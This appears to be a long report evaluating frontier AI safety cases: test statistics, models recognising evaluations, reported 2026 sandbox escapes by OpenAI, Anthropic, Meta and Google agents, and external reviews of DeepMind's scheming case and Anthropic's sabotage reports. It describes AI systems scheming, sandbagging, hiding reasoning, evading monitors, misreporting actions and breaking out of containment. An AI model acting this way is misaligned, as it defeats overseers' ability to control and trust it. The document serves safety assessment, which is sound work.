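Anthropic argues that it changed its policy because, if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful will set the pace and the responsible ones will lose the ability to do safety research. In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If it relies on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

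The table sets the reasons for going ahead beside ONR's treatment of the nearest equivalent at a nuclear plant.

| Developer's reason for not waiting | ONR's treatment of the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Waiting costs revenue | An operator may count profit lost because of the measure, but not plead that it can't afford it |
| The public would lose the model's benefits | Refused, like the argument for "keeping the lights on" |
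| The model helps with safety research | Perhaps admissible, if the operator can show a lower risk at its own plant |
| Competitors would go ahead with weaker safeguards | No direct equivalent, and ONR can't weigh national considerations |

Anthropic also asks whether a model's benefits exceed its risks, whereas a British operator has to weigh the cost of each safety measure against the harm it prevents, with a bias towards safety. Suppose a model brings £10 billion of benefits and £1 billion of expected harm, and a safeguard costing £100 million would halve the harm. The model passes Anthropic's test without the safeguard, but the British duty would require the developer to install it, because it prevents £500 million of harm for a fifth of that amount. Anthropic does promise a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs about the same, but it doesn't promise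 to delay for one.

The cost of delay is real but hard to measure. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" to earlier launches. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day he announced the latest delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the announcement may have reassured investors worried about an accident. A reviewer should at least ask why a cost the developer considers so important didn't show up in its share price.

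### Whether the comparison is fair

A developer can fairly object that nuclear operators don't race each other. If FirstEnergy had shut down Davis-Besse in December, no other reactor would have become more dangerous. When an AI developer stops, a less careful one may take its customers and researchers, so the total risk could rise. Nuclear operators also have decades of good practice to follow. ONR can ignore the electricity supply because ministers are responsible for it, but nobody has that job for AI, so if a developer ignored the wider consequences, nobody would consider them.

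A developer, however, profits from concluding that it should continue. It also knows less about its competitors' safeguards than its own, and every developer can make the same argument at once. Suppose five developers each contribute a fifth of an industry-wide risk of 1% a year, and each refuses to pause because the other four would carry on. All five may be right, but the public still faces that 1% annual risk, which no regulator would have approved.

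The competitor argument is best treated as a claim about risk, which needs evidence like any other. In the example, a developer that pauses removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, so the pause makes the world more dangerous only if the other four companies' combined risk rises by more than a quarter, from 0.8% to above 1%. A developer that relies on the argument should explain why it expects a pause of, say, six weeks to cause an increase that large. That expectation would be harder to justify than the claim that competitors will carry on, which is almost certainly true.

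Westover (2026), a writer at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety cases are the wrong tool for slowing down, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks.

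If no convincing case exists, a reviewer who applied the burden of proof strictly would have to say no. Westover objects that reviewers under pressure won't apply it strictly. What happened at Davis-Besse supports this objection, since the NRC drafted a shutdown order for the plant and then dropped it. This is a reason to be strict about the evidence for each claim a developer makes.

### Claims made in words

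According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for much stronger ones. Neither writer gives a figure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the claim into smaller ones and also gives their likelihoods in words. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, hidden tendency to pursue harmful aims in all circumstances, and gives four arguments for this. It argues that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such a tendency unlikely. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly and the details of how Anthropic trained the current models each make it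 somewhat unlikely.

Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each argument alone would move a reader from 50% to its figure. If the arguments are independent, together they reduce the probability to about one in 440, which justifies "very unlikely". If the same thing could undermine all of them, together they support a probability only a little below the one in ten given by the best single argument. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could have much of this effect, because it would look good both in the current assessment and in the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

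A decision to go ahead with a frontier AI system usually depends on four claims about reliability: that tests would reveal a dangerous capability, that the test environment is sealed, that safeguards block harmful requests, and that monitoring detects trouble in time for somebody to act.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A low test score may not mean that a model can't do something, because the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Anthropic used to allow for this by keeping a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In 2024 it dropped the figure and asked its staff for informal estimates instead, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

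In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published estimates that show how much one assumption can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

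METR didn't regard its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and more testing wouldn't close the gap, because the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that limit under one scoring method and well above it under the other two.

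For a decision about safety, a cautious reviewer would plan for the high figure, even though it probably overstates how much work the model can do without cheating. A model that finds a way round a test has demonstrated a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere, and the lowest figure doesn't reflect that skill because it excludes credit for cheating.

Tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within what the user had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model sometimes misreported its own actions and used outside tools without asking. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect some faults.

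OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases, so a faulty model could get several chances to pass. Suppose a test misses a serious fault one time in five. If retraining leaves the fault in place but changes the model enough to make each test result independent, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three rounds. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed, as she would ask the pump's owner about discarded test runs.

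### Ten thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times for a harmful behaviour and never sees it. By the 3/n shortcut, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. If customers use the model a million times a day, there could still be almost 300 failures a day. The developer would need three million failure-free runs to be equally confident of less than one failure a day, and more than a billion to be confident of less than one a year.

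The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit, and most failures may be harmless. But a developer who reports "no failures in 10,000 runs" has described test results without saying how many failures to expect in a day of real use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones and colleagues, describes a way to estimate rare behaviour without running millions of tests. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful output, which may be one in a million, rather than recording only a pass or fail. They then extrapolate from the few riskiest prompts, using the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

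Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of causing harm, the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest in 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a day's million prompts will have a one in 100 chance. Adding up the chances for all million prompts gives an expected 0.14 failures a day, or about one a week. The developer would almost certainly have seen no failures in its 10,000 test runs. From that result alone, it could say only that there would probably be fewer than 300 failures a day.

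Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Butler and Finelli rejected extrapolation for flight software, but they were considering extrapolating much further beyond the data. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer can also check its forecast against real use within days of release.

Another method is to concentrate the tests where failures are likely. Suppose one use in a thousand concerns a dangerous subject such as toxic chemicals. If the developer runs all 10,000 tests on that subject and sees no failures, the failure rate there is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. For a model used a million times a day, that means fewer than 0.3 failures a day on that subject. This is a thousand times stronger than the claim the same number of random tests across all uses would support, but it covers the whole model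 only if the model never fails on other subjects. The developer therefore has to know where the danger is, which the engineers at Davis-Besse did not. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton used a mathematical version of this idea on very small models and got better estimates than from ordinary random tests.

Developers can also replay past conversations and have the new model write the next reply, a method OpenAI described at the end of 2025. The prompts come from real use, so their mix roughly matches how people used the old model. But people will use a more capable model differently, and a developer can't fully replay a task in which the model acts on files or websites that have since changed.

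### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Unlike the pump in the earlier examples, a language model can often tell whether it is being tested. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 92%. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better at this.

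*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This breaks the condition that tests represent the demands the system will meet in service. Leaving hot water out of a pump's tests makes the results misleading for one kind of demand, but a model that behaves differently when tested can make its results misleading for every kind.

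If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about its reliability. The table shows how many of the developer's 10,000 clean runs still provide such evidence.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that provide information | Failure rate not excluded | Daily failures not excluded, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
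| 50% | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

A developer could accept a model that recognised half its tests, since this only doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. If the model recognised nearly all of them, the tests would provide little evidence. OpenAI's guidelines say developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which they would stop, according to The Indian Express. Such a level is useful only if the developer can measure how often its model recognises tests, but a model may do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

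The table shows the worst case. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, and a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would also behave well if it mistook real use for a test. Recognising a test could even make the results look worse, if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and plays along. But a developer who relies on clean results has to rule out that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and clean results can't do that.

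### Sealed test environments

Until the summer of 2026, developers commonly assumed that a model under test couldn't affect anyone outside the test. This assumption let them test dangerous skills without first checking whether the model was safe. Several developers found that the assumption was false.

In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, surrounds them with several separate barriers, and has its strongest models continually try to break out. It also monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

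The changes came in stages. In September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The count of successful tests restarts at zero after a repair, so the months of apparently successful isolation before July aren't evidence about the barriers OpenAI built afterwards. Attacks by OpenAI's own models are better evidence because the attackers are about as capable as the models they stand in for. But the attackers may share those models' blind spots, and their attacks can't show whether the barriers will hold against the next, more capable model.

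Anthropic made a similar discovery, announcing on 30 July that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations that were supposed to be closed but that staff had misconfigured. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs, and a developer who checked only 10,000 runs would have had about an 81% chance of finding none.

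Even that figure may be too reassuring, because most of the 141,000 runs may have been properly sealed, giving the model no opportunity to misbehave. If only 1,000 runs had a live connection, the rate among them was 3 in 1,000. A reviewer needs to know both how many environments the engineers left open and how often a model misbehaved in one.

Other companies had the same problem. Meta said in August that its model had reached the internet and attacked another company because of a misconfiguration during testing by a contractor. Google reported in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Four developers had the same kind of failure within a few months. Together, these failures suggest a common weakness in how the industry sets up tests, though each company could treat its own as a one-off mistake. A safety case that assumed a properly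 configured test environment would need evidence that somebody had checked the configuration before each run.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers try to stop people from using a model for harmful purposes, such as making a biological weapon. They train it to refuse and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The usual measure of these safeguards is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past them.

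Vishwarupe and colleagues collect reasons to distrust this measure. They cite research finding that comparisons between systems often depend more on how the testers measured than on how good the attacks were. In another study, models gave answers that fooled every monitor the researchers tested. Developers often withhold their prompts and scoring rules, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a developer that can't share its evidence, even confidentially, may still report the result but shouldn't use it to justify a release. NRC staff took the same approach when they gave FirstEnergy no credit for its poorly recorded inspections.

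A low success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose what to ask and try again. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes a thousand different attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1%. The safeguards' reliability therefore depends mostly on how quickly the developer spots a persistent user and whether that user can open another account. Random testing can't measure this reliability, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

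Anthropic measures its protection against biological weapons by paying outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. It also set a goal of building an automated attacker at least as good as all of them together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing the automated attacker with the paid attacks from April to September.

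This compares the attackers with each other, but a decision to release depends on how many holes neither has found. A developer could estimate that number from the overlap between their findings, as ecologists estimate fish populations by tagging fish and counting how many they catch again. Suppose the outsiders find 40 holes, the automated system finds 60, and 30 are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the system's 60, so their 40 are probably about half of all holes, which suggests a total of 80. The two lists contain 70 different holes, so about ten remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both kinds of attacker tend to find the same easy holes, and it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic accepts that it can't guarantee its protections against attackers who keep adapting.

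### Monitoring and response

Developers rely on monitors to catch whatever gets past the other safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's activity afterwards from controls that block an action before it happens. Reviewing afterwards is enough for damage the company can undo, such as bad code, but not for a leak of the model.

OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, which miss few harmful actions. This usually brings many false alarms. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 alerts a day, and roughly one in a thousand is real. Reading them at two minutes each would take 42 people working full time, and they would probably soon start to skim.

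The guidelines guard against slow human responses by pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and the person on call responds in time to 90% of the alerts. Without the automatic pause, about one harmful action in seven would continue. The pause reduces this to one in twenty because stopping the action no longer depends on a timely response. The person can still acknowledge an alert and misjudge it, and a team whose runs are often paused will be tempted to give fewer alerts high priority.

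Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write such reasoning and still act badly, so OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training. That may not be enough, because some advanced internal models at the leading companies have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations, according to unnamed Axios sources cited in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Unnamed sources are weak evidence, but the developers haven't published a miss rate that would settle the question.

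The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of response times. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old records. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to develop the next one, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, 14 days without trouble give only about an even chance of another 14 under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule. The developer learns more from a wait if it spends the time testing the model and reading the logs. Google's break-ins happened in May and became public in mid-September, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before outsiders knew about them.

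## What external reviews of AI safety cases have found

Outsiders have published few detailed reviews of a developer's argument that a particular model is safe. One of the most thorough examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That safety case addressed the risk of scheming, in which a misaligned AI system (one with aims its developer didn't intend) secretly pursues those aims. A scheming model might, for example, hide a flaw in code it writes for the company or quietly spoil an experiment.

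DeepMind argued that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. This is an inability argument, and it doesn't depend on showing that the system's aims are good. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm and relies on safeguards to stop it.

The inability argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI would need both stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. Basic situational awareness means knowing enough about its own circumstances, such as how the company runs and monitors it, to make use of them. In the second branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm through misalignment.

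DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed. For the second branch, DeepMind gave Gemini five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The second branch looks strong because it holds if Gemini lacks either stealth or situational awareness. A reader who is 90% sure that Gemini lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one, if those doubts are independent. But if she is only 95% sure of the first branch, the whole argument has a 94% chance of holding. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the comparison with employees, which no test of Gemini can settle.

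### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. Most belonged to an AI governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and some had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

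The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method that John Rushby and team member Robin Bloomfield developed for building and challenging safety cases. A reviewer breaks the case into claims, arguments and evidence, then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step if true. In the emergency pump example, "the engineers tested the pump only with cold water" is a defeater for the claim that the tests represent real emergencies. The owner can answer it by showing that hot water never reaches the pump, or by testing with hot water. If the owner can do neither, they have to estimate the remaining risk, and somebody has to accept it openly. Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion.

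Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. The team then checked the case's purpose, scope and logic, modelled the system it described, and independently worked out how such a system could cause severe harm. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

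The list published by Barrett and colleagues contains twenty defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them in its paper, including that an AI might act too fast for human overseers and that companies have financial reasons to weaken oversight. Barrett and colleagues praised this openness and thought the case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. But DeepMind had not estimated how much these ten defeaters mattered or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

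Many of the faults were apparent on first reading. The reviewers note that if they had been in regular contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing it.

### What DeepMind left undefined

DeepMind cited the safety case in Gemini's model card, the document that accompanies a released model, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on it in deciding to release Gemini or regarded it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their criticism is too harsh, because a research paper can leave out things that a case for release must include.

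DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm" in the case. In another paper, its researchers had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers had to set their own threshold, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also didn't describe the system it was making claims about. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or together with its tools, its memory and the software that lets it work as an agent. The reviewers mapped the whole system as eleven components, including the people who assign and check the work, the software that assembles the prompts, and the monitors. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. An agent that remembers earlier sessions could gradually learn about its surroundings,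 and a single-session test of the language model wouldn't reveal this.

The case was just as vague about where the system would be used. DeepMind wrote that it covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. The reviewers concluded that the potential harm was severe, that many people could be exposed to it, and that overseers might not be able to control it. In the car or aircraft industry, a system with those risks would need the strictest level of evidence.

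DeepMind expected the case to cover Gemini's immediate successors for about four months, but named no measurable event after which it would stop applying. Barrett and colleagues consider this a particular problem because situational awareness and planning make an AI product more useful, so DeepMind was working to add the abilities that the safety case relied on Gemini lacking.

### Whether severe harm needs stealth

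DeepMind labelled its evidence for the first branch "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees and no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without hiding anything.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody made a change through a privileged channel and the usual controls missed the fault.

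The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The losses from the CrowdStrike outage pass the threshold. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents and that its paper was about deliberate scheming, but its main claim was broader, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind supported this with the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the CrowdStrike outage disproves by the reviewers' definition. A misaligned model with the same access could submit a harmful change as easily as a careless engineer, and switching it off afterwards would not undo the crashes. DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim about long, hidden campaigns of sabotage, but it would need better evidence than the comparison with employees.

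The reviewers also doubted that the two abilities had to come from the model itself. An employee might paste details of the security system into a prompt, giving the model awareness it couldn't have gained alone. A long series of harmless steps could add up to something harmful without any one step looking suspicious. If so, a model could be dangerous with much less skill than DeepMind's threshold assumed.

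Some routes to harm on the reviewers' list don't require a misaligned model. Staff might rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to supervise. In another scenario, a researcher tests an agent in an enclosed environment but gives it a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. To cause harm, that agent would need hacking skill and the ability to plan. Stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't required. The reviewers judged this scenario moderately plausible in April 2026. In May, Gemini broke into three companies in one of the containment failures described in the previous section. The break-ins show that this kind of mistake can happen at Google, but not that severe harm was likely.

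### What the tests measured

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one puzzle, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven tests as about three, much as the technician's 2,020 pump starts counted as only about twenty.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. One required the model to hide evidence of what it had done, and the other to get forbidden content past a monitoring program. Gemini did badly on both. Two of the other tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

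A model can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but gave no argument to rule it out. Sandbagging would affect both sets of tests, so the doubts about stealth and situational awareness aren't independent. If there is a 5% chance that Gemini sandbagged throughout, the tests can't establish the second branch with 99% confidence, however badly Gemini scored.

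The reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking, for each result, whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tests and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They published no numbers because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the exercise found it a useful discipline but called the outputs "not directly useful".

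DeepMind had a chance to comment on the draft, but the paper contains no response from the company. The reviewers report no changes to the safety case and describe its gaps as typical of the field.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic gave its reviewers much more access. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, leaving backdoors in code and skewing decisions in major governments. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

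According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a review by its internal stress-testing team, and samples of data from its earlier safety assessments. Key employees answered questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether anyone had made a whistleblower complaint about the report. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the most important assumptions, though it couldn't publish the answers. It judged the redactions reasonable, and Anthropic agreed to describe part of the redacted evidence in the public version.

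The main dispute concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that simple deception might not need much reasoning. A model could act on a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing anything incriminating, and Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to carry out a complicated plan because it was easy to trick with malicious prompts. The reviewers thought this was very weak evidence, because a capable system can also be gullible.

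The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic resolved more issues than the difference between the totals.

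### Opus 4.6 and later models

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers eight routes to harm and four general claims. The reviewers again saw the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. They agreed once more that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they had two major objections.

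The reviewers were concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour, many of which used artificial scenarios. They also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made them suspect there was more. They were also concerned that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, since the company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. The reviewers were uncertain whether to accept the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic.

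During the review, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. An inspector should react the same way to a pump logbook that overstates failures, since an error in the cautious direction still shows that the records are unreliable.

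METR admits that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The people who decided to release the model didn't have this evidence. It is also weak evidence about slower routes to harm, such as poisoning a later model's training data, which wouldn't have caused a major incident within weeks.

Anthropic revised its report again after receiving the criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the February version and one it received on 3 March, and expected the public version to change accordingly. Later that month, METR (2026) described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring and security systems that the report relied on. The staff member found new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the report's main claims.

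The next review was less favourable. In a broader risk report, also from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The reviewers gave little weight to another staff survey, because their own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before it could automate all of the work. By the time the review came out in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

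For Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi (2026) commented on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should request one next time.

### Putting a number on confidence

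None of these reviewers calculated how confident a reader should be in the case as a whole. A team also led by Steve Barrett had tried this the year before in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), using an existing template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template's main claim was that releasing the system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. This depended on the claims that, even without safeguards, the system wouldn't help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

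The team applied two methods from Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true. In the product method, the analyst multiplies her confidence in the components together, which is valid if they are independent. In the sum-of-doubts method, she adds up her doubts and subtracts the total from one. This gives a lower limit on her confidence, whether or not the doubts are related. To be 95% confident in the fragment, she needs the following confidence in each component:

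product: 0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.993

With 90% confidence in each of seven components, which would be high for a prediction about criminals, overall confidence is 48% if the confidences are multiplied and only 30% if the doubts are added up and subtracted from 100%. A full safety case has many more components. One with fifty would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach about 95% overall.

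By the 3/n shortcut, an expert would need about 420 similar judgements, all correct, to justify her 99.3% confidence. Even 95% confidence in the whole case would leave a worst-case chance of disaster of at least one in twenty.

The team thought such high confidence would be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, such as how attackers will use a model. Outsiders also can't easily reproduce an expert's private reasoning. The team therefore proposed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Their version uses language models as the experts, so anyone can rerun the process and read the reasoning. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, however. If the models' errors overlapped as much as those of Kohli's nine judges, the whole panel could miss the same kind of attack.

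A second argument for the same claim would help if no single defeater could undermine both. Two independent arguments that are each 92% convincing would together exceed the 99.3% mark. A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of losses above a certain sum is below a stated percentage, and be more confident in it.

Feakins and colleagues point out another problem with the template, which the arithmetic didn't address. It attaches evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument to connect them. A reader can't sensibly assign a probability to a step that the developer hasn't written down. The 2025 team found that trying to produce numbers could improve a safety case even when the numbers weren't credible, probably because it exposes gaps like this one.

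### Whether a safety case can justify high confidence

Some critics think developers should publish numbers anyway. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety policies of five AI companies, mostly the versions from early 2025. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They found that no company stated how much risk it would accept after taking precautions, or had a process for estimating that risk.

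They also objected that the companies dealt with the dangers they had thought of and said little about the rest. Anthropic's policy at the time required a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because the company didn't yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood danger should make the total estimate higher and more uncertain, and that leaving it out treats its risk as zero.

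Some external reviewers want companies to publish estimates even if these are guesses, as NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure, so that others can challenge them. They expect honest figures to show that the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic said it dropped its sixfold safety buffer because the science was too immature to support a figure. That is a fair reply, but a company that can't estimate a risk within a factor of six also has trouble justifying calling it "very low".

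Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considers a standard under which a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, stays below 0.25%. He estimates a less than 20% chance that companies will manage to make safety cases to this standard if AI systems that outperform the best human experts at almost everything arrive within four years of his writing.

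One reason is the risk of scheming. Even if all the available evidence turned out well, which he gives perhaps a 15% chance, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Meeting the 0.25% standard would then require further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk about twelvefold. He thinks there is a 40% chance that control measures can't achieve even a tenfold cut without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that they can't achieve a fourfold one. A tenfold cut would leave a 0.3% risk and a fourfold cut 0.75%, both above the standard. The company would also have to protect its models from the most capable government hackers, which he considers very hard in that time.

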